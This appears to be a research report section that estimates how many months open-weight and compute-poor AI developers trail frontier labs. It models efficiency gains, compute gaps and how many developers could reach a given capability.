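Training needs much more memory than running a model. To train a 14-billion-parameter model on one 80 GB chip, the guide recommends QLoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed in 4 bits and trains a small set of added parameters. Updating all 14 billion parameters takes eight such chips. The guide also advises adding 20% to 30% to the budget for failed runs.

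Even DeepSeek-V3 can run on a server that costs about $10,000 and has one consumer graphics card, if most of the model stays in ordinary memory. Zhao and colleagues put its speed at nearly 20 tokens per second, which is fast enough to answer one person's questions but far too slow to produce training data. At that rate, generating the 4 billion tokens that DeepSeek used to train its distilled R1 models would take more than six years.

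## How far behind compute-poor developers have been

If only the largest developers benefited from efficiency gains, everyone else should fall further behind each year. Researchers usually check this with open-weight models, because anyone can test them and many of the best come from Chinese companies with about a tenth of frontier compute or less. In most measurements from 2025 and 2026, the best open-weight models were two to ten months behind the best closed ones. Non-profits that train their own models are a year or more behind, and a developer with a single server is probably four to six years behind.

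### How researchers compute a lag in months

The basic method measures an open-weight model's lag from the date when a closed model first reached its score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this with Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had already reached. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, 2026, counting from Fable 5.1's release.

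The measured lag depends on the end date researchers choose. It grows daily until a better open-weight model appears, and by December 3 it was 93 days. But Moonshot had been selling access to K3.1 Pro since October 23, as Willison (2026) noted at the time in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Measured to that date, the lag was only 52 days, which better indicates how quickly a company can train such a model.

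Epoch AI instead averages the lag over time, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the last day when the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that model. The average lag was four months.

Epoch AI's rule for when an open-weight model has caught up with a closed one is generous to open-weight models. Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from random samples of the test results, and the open-weight model counts as caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of those recalculations. If the open-weight model's best estimate has to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag becomes six months.

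Another way to measure the lag is to take each test separately and count the time from when a closed model first passes some score, such as 50%, to when an open-weight model does. For example, DeepSeek-R1 passed several scores that OpenAI's o1-preview had passed 4.3 months earlier. This method leaves out scores that no open-weight model has reached yet, so it measures the age of the closed models that open ones now match, rather than how long open ones will take to match today's best.

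All of these methods use release dates, so they miss any lead that a company has with models it hasn't released.

### The main measurements

Epoch AI's four-month figure is slightly higher than its three-month average for January 2023 to October 2025. The gap in ECI points also grew slightly, from about 7 to 8, which is similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Government testers have found somewhat longer lags. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December.

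*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), put leading open-weight models' lag in hacking skills at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used a hacking-skills version of Epoch AI's index and found that the successor to GLM-5.2 was six to seven months behind in October.

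| Measurement | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability | Best on each day, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability | Best on each day, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 by the stricter rule) |
| 9 public tests | First to pass each score, 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| 8 private tests | First to pass each score, 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| CAISI, general ability | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, April 2026 | 8 months |
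| CAISI, general ability | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |
| AISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, hacking | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, general ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 2 months at release, 3 a month later |

In February 2026, Nathan Lambert also estimated that the gap was about six months and holding steady. He warned in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that after each impressive release, people say open models have never been closer to the frontier.

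Kimi K3.1 Pro shows why release-day comparisons can mislead. In October, as Willison reported, it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which is separate from the Progress Index. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 each scored 53. By early December, the top closed models led it by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

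K3.1 Pro also did worse in Agent Arena, which ranks models by signs of success and failure in users' sessions with AI agents. It placed first among open-weight models but 13th overall, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026).

### Why private tests show a larger lag

Developers can tune a model to a test whose questions are public, and the questions can leak into the training data. Developers of open-weight models may do more of this tuning, since high scores help them attract users and investors. CAISI found signs that GLM-5.2 performs worse on non-public tests than on public ones. Z.ai said the model's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly worse than even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a non-public test of translating programs between programming languages.

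| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (private, programming) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public, programming) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (public, science) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |

Factors other than tuning and leaks could also explain the larger lag on private tests. Scores on GPQA Diamond are so high that even a much better model could gain only a few points. Private tests also tend to measure different things. All three reasoning tests in the comparison of 17 tests were private, so part of the larger lag may come from the kind of task. AISI found a similar difference between short and long tasks. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on narrow hacking problems but almost seven months behind on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

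Some private tests may also exaggerate the lag. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, where faulty settings can lower the scores. CAISI avoided this by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers, and it reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check its setup. OpenAI's access to some of the questions in another private test, FrontierMath, could have helped its models reach a given score earlier.

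Even so, the private tests probably measure the gap more accurately for unfamiliar work. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) describes closed models as generally more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores.

### Compute used by models of similar ability

The best-known pair of similarly capable models is DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1. The estimate that o1 took ten times as much training compute as R1 is a guess, which assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute in post-training. Epoch AI's data include other pairs with ECI scores within two points of each other.

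| Open-weight model | Closed model | ECI scores | Training compute (FLOP) | Ratio | Time between releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | GPT-4 (June 2023) | 121 and 122 | 2.3×10²⁴* and 2.1×10²⁵ | 9× | 10 months |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 142 and 142 | 4.0×10²⁴ and 3.3×10²⁵ | 8× | 3 months |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Grok 4 | 146 and 147 | 4.2×10²⁴ and 5.0×10²⁶* | 120× | 5 months |
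| Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5 | 148 and 150 | 5.8×10²⁴ and 6.6×10²⁵* | 11× | 6 months |

\* Epoch AI rates these estimates as speculative.

Three of the four ratios are close to ten. Grok 4 is the exception, and Epoch AI thinks xAI's recent models are probably inefficient for their size. The scores are also uncertain. The range for Kimi K2.5, for example, is 145 to 155.

DeepSeek and Moonshot released their models later than their American rivals did, so the ratios don't show that they were ten times as efficient. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, it falls about threefold in the six months between GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5. That leaves a factor of nearly four unexplained. Distillation, inefficient training at OpenAI, tuning to tests or an error in the estimate for GPT-5 could each account for some of it.

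A fairer comparison uses models trained with similar compute at about the same time. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, trained with 4.9×10²⁴ FLOP, and Alibaba released a version of Qwen3 trained with 4.8×10²⁴ FLOP. Alibaba's model scored 146 on the ECI, and OpenAI's scored 141. The uncertainty ranges overlap, and OpenAI may have kept its best methods for its closed models. Still, the comparison gives no sign that Alibaba was missing methods that matter at that scale.

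### Whether the steady lag shows that efficiency gains spread

Anson Ho of Epoch AI tentatively attributes the steady lag to a compute gap that hasn't changed much. But a steady compute gap keeps the lag steady only if smaller developers also get the efficiency gains. Suppose a large developer has r times as much compute as a small one, both increase their compute h-fold a year, and the compute needed for a given ability falls g-fold a year for both. The small developer then reaches each level of ability later by:

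lag in years = log r / log(g·h)

If the compute gap is tenfold and compute triples each year, which is roughly OpenAI's planned growth for 2026, the lag is 13 months when algorithmic efficiency also triples each year (g = 3) and 8 months when it grows tenfold (g = 10). The lag stays the same from year to year.

If the small developer got none of the efficiency gains, its disadvantage would grow by another factor of g every year, and its lag would keep lengthening. Open-weight models haven't fallen behind like this, so their developers must have obtained most of the gains or found a substitute such as distillation. Their lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests is about what a tenfold compute gap would produce if efficiency improves tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, so the lag can be explained without assuming that they have better methods than the leaders.

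DeepSeek's own models are more direct evidence. Between December 2024 and December 2025, their ECI scores rose from 133 for V3 to 146 for V3.2, while training compute rose only from 3.3×10²⁴ to 4.2×10²⁴ FLOP. Over about the same period, OpenAI's scores rose slightly less, from 143 for o1 to 154 for GPT-5.2.

Much of that improvement came from learning to train reasoning models, which OpenAI could already do. DeepSeek gained only about 4 points between the May 2025 version of R1 and V3.2, while the leading closed models gained about 6 between o3 and Gemini 3 Pro. Efficiency gains clearly reached DeepSeek, but once it had caught up on reasoning, they weren't enough for it to match the leaders' pace without more compute. In the comparison of 17 tests, the gap was likewise smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

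#### Open-weight developers with large budgets

The lag of open-weight models can be a poor measure of how far behind compute-poor developers are, because some companies that release these models have plenty of compute. According to Raschka, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind when it came out in 2024. By the 6ND formula, Meta used about 3.6×10²⁵ FLOP to train it, more than OpenAI had used for GPT-4.

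Moonshot has also become much less compute-poor. By Cunningham's estimate for Kimi K3, Moonshot trained it with about eight times as much compute as Kimi K2 a year earlier. K3 was 95 days behind at release by Raschka's figures, but that small lag doesn't show what Moonshot could have done if its compute had not grown.

Money for compute doesn't guarantee a short lag either. Amazon, one of the world's largest cloud companies, released the open-weight model Ergo in December 2026, and it was 175 days behind. Other companies, such as Alibaba, keep their best models closed, so measurements of open-weight models can miss them.

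Lambert is surprised that the leaders' advantages in compute, data and user feedback haven't produced a wider gap. He suggests that scaling laws may partly explain this. If each tenfold increase in compute brings only a modest improvement, a tenfold gap in compute produces only a modest gap in ability.

### What non-profit and academic groups have trained

Groups with a hundredth to a thousandth of frontier compute are years behind in the size of their training runs. In 2022, BigScience, a research collaboration led by Hugging Face, trained BLOOM with 3.7×10²³ FLOP. OpenAI had used almost as much for GPT-3 two years earlier. The Allen Institute for AI used about 1.1×10²⁴ FLOP for Olmo 3 in late 2025, less than half of Epoch AI's speculative estimate for an early version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI released in March 2022.

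Olmo 3 trails by much less in ability. Its 32-billion-parameter version scored 57.5 on GPQA after further training. GPT-4o scored 49.9 on the test's Diamond version in May 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5 in January 2025, so the leading models reached Olmo's level between those dates, roughly one to one and a half years before it did. This comparison is rough because Olmo's score may come from a different version of the test. The lag might also be longer on private tests.

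Olmo was therefore more than three and a half years behind in compute but less than two years behind in ability. Most of the difference between the two lags has to come from better methods, better data and distillation, so efficiency gains have reached developers of this size too. The lag can be shorter in a narrow field. Academics, for example, nearly matched AlphaFold 2 within seven months.

Google's Gemma 2 9B, from June 2024, is another example of what a small training run can achieve. Training it took 4.3×10²³ FLOP, slightly less than a thousandth of Grok 4's compute. Its ECI score of 120 was just below the 122 of the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which had taken about 50 times as much compute to train. A well-funded university could afford a run the size of Gemma's. But Google had its own research staff and much larger models to help with the training, so a university with the same compute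 might not do as well.

### What one server can train

In 2023, the Chinese company Baichuan trained a 7-billion-parameter model with 5×10²² FLOP, about what a server with eight H100s can perform in a year. The model scored 90 on the ECI, more than 30 points below GPT-4. A developer with one such server can now do better with the same compute because public methods and datasets have improved.

Small training runs can reproduce GPT-2. nanochat does so in three hours, seven years after OpenAI trained the original. GPT-3 is harder to match, since Epoch AI estimates that training it took 3.1×10²³ FLOP. If the roughly 15-fold efficiency gain that Patel and Han measured between 2019 and 2025 also applied to GPT-3, matching it would now take about 2×10²² FLOP, or three to six months on one server. The server's owner would then be about six years behind. This estimate is uncertain because Patel and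 Han measured the gain on much smaller runs and fairly easy tests.

It isn't clear whether a developer with one server could come close to GPT-4. If the compute needed to match Gemma 2 9B has fallen threefold a year since June 2024, it is now about 3×10²² FLOP, which a single server can perform in a year. The developer would then be a little under four years behind. At Patel and Han's slower rate of 1.57-fold a year, the same run would need about 1.4×10²³ FLOP and take roughly two to four years. Either way, the developer would have little compute left for experiments or mistakes.

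### Training a model and downloading one

A small team that downloads a model can be much closer to the frontier than one that trains its own. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, as of August 2025, models that fit on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models from at most a year earlier. Companies with far more compute trained most of those models, so the finding applies to how far behind small teams are when they use models, not when they train them.

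Many people who can download the largest open-weight models still cannot run them on their own hardware. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up about 1.4 terabytes even in a 4-bit format, as 问舟 points out. That is more than twice the GPU memory of a server with eight H100s. A team with one such server has to rent more hardware, pay a company to run the model, or choose a smaller model.

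Paying someone else to run an open-weight model can be cheap. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a long hacking test cost $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 for each of six versions of the browser. Someone with a few thousand dollars could therefore use a capability that they could not realistically train into a model from scratch.

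## Whether cheaper training closes the gap with the leaders

Open-weight developers have stayed a few months behind the leaders, but that record alone does not show whether further efficiency gains will let smaller developers catch up. If an efficiency gain reaches every developer, more of them can afford to train a model with any given capability, but the largest still reach new capabilities first. Whether their lead eventually disappears depends partly on how researchers measure it.

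### Why leaders stay ahead when everyone shares a gain

A new method helps large developers as well as small ones, so Pilz and colleagues conclude that large investors will usually be the first to discover new capabilities, including dangerous ones. An efficiency gain can even widen the practical gap for a while. If a product is useless below some level of performance and only the largest developers can reach that level, they face no competition from smaller developers until costs fall further.

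Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) had already made this argument about data in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, and Pilz and colleagues adapted it to compute. Tucker's team asked whether AI companies with little data would catch up if models needed less of it. Let f(d) be the performance that a developer gets from d units of data. The paper includes two simple ways to model an improvement:

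f_new(d) = f(a·d), with a > 1

f_new(d) = f(d + c), with c > 0

Better training methods mostly multiply developers' effective compute by the same factor, which leaves the ratio between them unchanged. A free dataset or a downloadable model works more like adding the same amount of compute for every developer, whatever their budget, which reduces the ratio. If one developer has 10 units of compute and another has 1,000, giving each 100 more cuts the ratio from 100 to 10.

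### Ceilings, spending, secrecy and released weights

Leaders keep their advantage only while better performance remains possible and useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so extra compute now improves them very little and small developers can catch up. Pilz and colleagues add that a leader may still keep its customers, for example by building its model into products they already use. A tiny advantage can also be enough to win direct contests such as financial trading or lawsuits.

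Leaders have also increased their spending much faster than other developers. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. Epoch AI estimates that compute spending is now growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. A university with a constant budget falls behind each company by that company's growth factor every year, even if it learns every new method immediately.

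Secret methods and custom chips add to the leaders' advantage. A company's own teams can probably use its chips earlier and more cheaply than outsiders can. Releasing a model's weights reduces the advantage, because people who only want to use the model no longer have to pay for training.

### A fixed budget against a growing one

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that the gap will shrink even if leaders keep raising their spending exponentially. It compares a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with a leader that starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year. Each year, cheaper chips give both developers 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, and better methods make each unit of compute 2.8 times as effective.

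The paper assumes the scaling law L = 1070·C^(−0.155) + 1.7, where L is the loss and C is effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for better methods. The irreducible 1.7 is the same for both developers, so it cancels out and the gap is:

ΔL = A·[(g_h·g_a)^t · C₀]^(−α) − A·[(g_h·g_a·g_i)^t · C₀]^(−α)

Here A is 1070, α is 0.155 and t is time in years. The yearly growth factors are g_h for hardware, g_a for methods and g_i for the leader's spending. C₀ is the compute that $1,000 buys at the start, about 10²⁰ FLOP. The table gives the reducible loss for each developer.

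| Years | Leader's spending relative to the small developer's | Small developer's loss | Leader's loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.6× | 0.688 | 0.565 | 0.123 |
| 3 | 45× | 0.450 | 0.249 | 0.201 |
| 10 | 340,000× | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 |
| 20 | 110 billion× | 0.012 | 0.000 | 0.012 |

The leader pulls ahead quickly at first, then runs out of loss to remove while the small developer continues to improve. The gap is largest at:

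t = ln[ln(g_h·g_a·g_i) / ln(g_h·g_a)] / (α·ln g_i)

With these numbers, the peak comes after 3.3 years. More recent figures change that by about two months at most. Epoch AI finds that AI chips' performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, and the leaders' spending is growing three- to fourfold. Changing the exponent has a larger effect. With the value of 0.057 from OpenAI's 2020 scaling law, the peak comes after nine or ten years.

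The last row of the table is unrealistic, because the leader would be spending about $110 trillion on one training run, roughly the world's yearly economic output. Its spending growth would have to slow long before then.

The small developer also falls further behind in time, even as the gap in loss shrinks. It needs almost two years to match one year of the leader's progress, so it is nearly five years behind after ten years and nearly ten years behind after twenty.

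Gundlach and colleagues found stronger evidence of convergence for people who use models than for people who train them. On MMLU-Pro, models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens were catching up with the best models at any price. When they used parameter count as a rough proxy for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing, though they consider those data inconclusive.

### How much a small gap in loss matters

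After twenty years, the gap is 0.012, which is still large enough for an ideal judge to tell the two models apart from a fairly long paragraph. The paper calculates that, for a gap of ΔL, the judge would need about 2.65/ΔL tokens of text on average to tell which model predicts text better, with a 5% chance of error. That is 13 tokens when the gap is at its peak and 220 after twenty years.

Small differences in loss may also bring large differences in ability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed that AI companies use loss as a shared measure of progress. Davidmanheim, in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), quotes Pachocki as expecting "further transformative capabilities" once loss per token reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Davidmanheim also warns that companies split text into tokens differently, so their losses per token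 aren't directly comparable.

Kaplan (2026) of Anthropic points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, ability still rose over time about half as fast as it did among the best open-weight models (52%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%). Two developers' models can therefore have equal loss but very different abilities if only one developer is good at the later stages of training.

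The formula also implies that the leader's improvement shrinks every year, but the leaders' actual progress has been less smooth. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss on a private sample of its own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then. A sudden increase in compute or a new method could explain the acceleration without disproving long-run convergence, but leaders can evidently pull away again after years of slow progress. Nobody knows how low loss can go, so it is hard to tell how much room the leaders have left. Pachocki acknowledges this problem, according to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026).

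### Bounded and unbounded measures

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to other measures in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*. Let P(C) be the score of a model trained with effective compute C. They assume that the score changes smoothly and never falls as compute rises. The small developer's effective compute grows by a factor of a each year and the leader's by b, with b > a > 1. The gap closes in the long run if, for all such a and b and any starting compute C₀:

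P(bᵗ·C₀) − P(aᵗ·C₀) → 0 as t → ∞

On a bounded measure, such as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly, the gap always closes because both developers' scores rise towards the same upper limit. How soon the small developer gets close to that limit depends on its own progress, not the leader's.

On an unbounded measure, the gap closes only if the score grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute:

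P(C) / log log C → 0 as C → ∞

If a developer's C starts at C₀ and grows by a factor of b each year, log C after t years is t·log b + log C₀. If the other developer's C grows by a factor of a, the ratio of their logarithms approaches log b / log a over time. Taking a second logarithm turns this ratio into a difference, so the gap between the developers settles at a constant if the score equals log log C. If the score equals log C, the gap grows every year.

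This result requires that the derivative of P with respect to log log C eventually only rise or only fall. Otherwise, a score could rise in rare, steep steps. Even if its average growth were extremely slow, the leader would reach each step first and be a whole step ahead until the small developer reached it.

Very few useful unbounded measures grow slowly enough with compute for the gap to close. A measure that grows as log log C, where C is training compute, rises by only 0.26 when compute increases a millionfold, from 10²⁰ to 10²⁶ FLOP (using natural logarithms). If an unbounded measure improves noticeably with compute, the leader will probably keep its advantage.

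### How the same ability can give either answer

Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who use AI agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants it to make fewer mistakes between checks. The other wants the agent to complete the longest possible task at a tolerable error rate. The first engineer's measure cannot exceed 100%, while the second's has no upper limit.

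The paper illustrates this with data from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR measures tasks by how long they take a person, and the length of task that leading models complete in half of their attempts has doubled about every seven months. Fogelson and colleagues assume that a fixed-budget developer was level with GPT-4 in March 2023 and has since moved along the same trend at 55% of the leaders' speed. The table applies their formulas.

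| Years after March 2023 | Leader's task length | Small developer's task length | Leader's success on one-hour tasks | Small developer's success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 minutes | 6 minutes | 12% | 12% |
| 3 | 3.5 hours | 42 minutes | 75% | 42% |
| 5 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 96% | 69% |
| 10 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | Over 99.9% | 97% |

The gap on one-hour tasks almost disappears, but the gap in the length of tasks models can complete keeps growing. These figures are illustrative, and leading models are already ahead of the trend. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, could work for at least 16 hours, compared with about four on the trend.

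Accuracy and error rates differ in the same way. If a task takes T tokens, Fogelson and colleagues approximate the error rate ε as T times the reducible loss, which gives:

log(1/ε) ≈ α·log C − log(A·T)

Accuracy can't exceed 100%, but log(1/ε), which measures the error rate ε in orders of magnitude, has no upper limit. Suppose two developers both start with a 10% error rate, and their compute grows at the rates assumed for the table above. After ten years, the small developer's error rate is 1.3% and the leader's is 0.23%. After twenty, the rates are 0.16% and 0.005%. Between those two points, the gap in accuracy shrinks from about 1 percentage point to 0.15, but the ratio of their error rates grows from 5.5 to 30.

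Tucker and colleagues explained in 2020 why such small differences can matter. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% increases the expected number of successful tasks before the first error from 99 to 999. Someone who checks every answer would barely notice the difference, but an agent that must complete hundreds of steps without a mistake would become far more useful.

A chess program on a cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so a leader's extra compute no longer matters against human players, though it may still help against another program.

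Researchers switch to harder tests once AI models' scores approach the maximum, which makes published comparisons more difficult to interpret. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI's o1 made the existing tests too easy and so "reset the choice of benchmarks, along with the gap". The gap on an old test may therefore shrink only because the leaders' scores can't rise much further.

### Whether dangerous capabilities have a threshold

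Some harms become possible once a model reaches a fixed level of ability. Fogelson and colleagues cite automating a phishing campaign and guiding a novice through key steps towards a biological or chemical weapon. Above that level, a better model may add little, so the leaders' continued advantage does not prevent the harm. If progress is shared, developers with small fixed budgets will eventually reach that level too.

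In this model, small developers fall further behind the leaders with each later capability. At 55% of the leaders' speed, a small developer gets a capability that leaders reached in year three about two and a half years after them, and one that leaders reached in year six about five years after them. Pilz and colleagues consider this interval crucial for preparing defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. If a leader releases the weights of an AI system that has the capability, the interval ends immediately.

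Other harms depend on whether attackers are ahead of defenders. An attacker with a weaker model finds fewer useful software flaws if defenders have already used a stronger one to find and fix them. Even when models are near a performance ceiling, a large company can run many more copies for defence than an attacker can for attack. Tucker and colleagues therefore argue that wider access could increase or reduce misuse, depending on how much defences improve.

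But a lead in ability doesn't guarantee protection. Finding software flaws and fixing them are different skills, and attackers can exploit a known flaw until users install the update. Pilz and colleagues warn that biology may favour attackers even more, because a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one. Biological weapons therefore seem to depend more on whether attackers reach a fixed level of ability than on whether defenders stay ahead of them. Hacking depends partly on who is ahead, although simple attacks on people who never update their software also need only a fixed level of ability.

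### Where the assumption of shared progress could fail

The calculation assumes that both developers get the same yearly improvements in chips and methods. Secrecy about methods could slow the small developer. If better methods multiplied its effective compute by 1.5 a year instead of 2.8, while the leader still got the full gain, the gap in loss would peak at 0.37 instead of 0.20. After ten years it would still be 0.25, almost three times as large as with shared progress. Export controls could also keep some developers from getting better chips.

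Fogelson and colleagues point out that the gap on a bounded measure still closes eventually unless shared progress stops completely. They treat methods that save more compute in larger runs as faster growth in the leader's compute, and reach the same conclusion. But a developer might have to wait decades for the gap to close, so this is little help.

Leaders could also use their own models to speed up research. Pilz and colleagues suggest in a footnote that companies with more compute could run more and better automated researchers. Anthropic argues that public tests can't measure how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that direct evidence has to come from inside AI companies. If leaders' private progress kept accelerating, their effective compute would grow faster than the exponential bᵗ, and the gap could grow even on a measure that grows as slowly as log log C.

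The assumption about spending could be wrong in a way that helps the small developer. Epoch AI expects that the top companies may use a much larger share of the world's AI compute within a few years, after which their compute growth would depend more on how fast total chip production grows. If their compute then grew no faster than a smaller developer's, the ratio between them would stop rising. If that ratio stayed at ten, for example, the gap on any measure proportional to log C would stay the same.

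## How the assumption changes forecasts of the number of capable developers

Estimates of the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability range from 1.24-fold to 60-fold. A developer with a hundredth of the compute that a capability requires today would wait 21 years for it at the slowest rate and a little over one year at the fastest. The assumed rate therefore largely determines how many developers are forecast to have that capability, and how long rules aimed at a few large companies would be enough.

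### Waiting times for a hundredfold shortfall

Take a capability that requires 10²⁶ FLOP today, about a fifth of the compute used to train Grok 4, and a developer that can afford 10²⁴. If R is the ratio between the two and the requirement falls g-fold a year, the wait is:

years = log R / log g

Patel and Han's experiment with small models, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, produced the two lowest rates, 1.24-fold a year for better model recipes alone and 1.57-fold for recipes and data together. The threefold rate is the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, rounded up from 2.7. The tenfold rate is Anson Ho's later best guess for Epoch AI, and the 60-fold rate is the high end of MIRI's estimate of catch-up progress.

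| Yearly fall in compute | What the rate covers | Wait with constant compute | Wait with constant spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.24× | Model recipes, small runs | 21 years | 7.5 years |
| 1.57× | Recipes and data, small runs | 10 years | 5.4 years |
| 3× | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 4.2 years | 3.1 years |
| 10× | All training | 2 years | 1.7 years |
| 60× | Catch-up, 2023 to 2025 | 1.1 years | 1.0 years |

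The last column also includes the 49% yearly growth in chips' performance per dollar that Epoch AI reports. That growth alone would close a hundredfold gap in under 12 years, so the 21-year wait applies only to a developer whose hardware never improves. Chip improvements make little difference at the fast rates.

A single estimate can also leave the wait uncertain. With constant compute, Ho's 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold gives a wait of 6.6 years at the low end and 14 months at the high end. Scher's own forecast of about 20-fold gives 18 months.

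The five rates also measure different things. Patel and Han's rates come from pre-training runs that used at most a hundred-thousandth of this developer's compute. The 60-fold rate includes gains from training on a leader's outputs, which a developer can get only while it has access to a suitable teacher. A wait of two to four years therefore looks more plausible than either extreme, though the evidence is too weak to rule out a much shorter or longer one.

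The starting figure of 10²⁶ may also be too high. Patel and Han note that frontier companies train on up to 100 times as much data as would be best for training efficiency alone, because this makes their models cheaper to run. A developer that wanted only the capability could save some of that compute by training a larger model on less data.

### An illustrative count of developers

To turn waiting times into a number of developers, a forecast needs to know how many developers have each level of compute. Nobody has good data on this, so the following distribution is purely illustrative. Suppose ten developers can afford 10²⁶ FLOP today, and the number that can afford a capability rises as the square root of the fall in its cost. There are then about 32 developers with at least 10²⁵ FLOP and 100 with at least 10²⁴. If budgets stay constant, the number able to train the model after t years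 is:

N = 10 · g^(s·t)

The square root corresponds to s = ½. A smaller s means fewer developers just below the leaders. The table gives the number of capable developers after two years for three values of s.

| Yearly fall in compute | s = ⅓ | s = ½ | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.24× | 12 | 12 | 15 |
| 1.57× | 14 | 16 | 25 |
| 3× | 21 | 30 | 90 |
| 10× | 46 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 60× | 153 | 600 | 36,000 |

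The rate of progress matters most. On a logarithmic scale, 60-fold a year is 19 times as fast as 1.24-fold, while the values of s in the table differ only threefold. The distribution matters a great deal if progress is fast but little if it is slow. An error in the starting number changes the forecast by the same factor, so twice as many developers today would mean twice as many in two years.

Compute would not rule out the figure of 36,000, absurd as it looks. If the requirement falls 60-fold a year, it reaches about 2.8×10²² FLOP in two years, which a server with eight H100s can perform in four to eight months. Anyone with roughly $100,000 could pay for the training run, so the number of capable developers would depend on how many people had the skill and a reason to do it.

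### What the calculation omits

The calculation assumes that a developer uses all its compute for one successful training run. In Denain and Wu's data, final training runs accounted for about a tenth to a quarter of spending on research and development compute. If the developer with 10²⁴ FLOP can use only a fifth of it for the final run, it falls short by a factor of 500. The wait then grows from 4.2 years to 5.7 if algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, and from 2 years to 2.7 if it improves tenfold a year.

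The calculation also leaves out talent, the cost of expert data, delays in learning new methods and the possibility that efficiency gains are smaller in small training runs. All of these would reduce the number of capable developers, while rising budgets would increase it.

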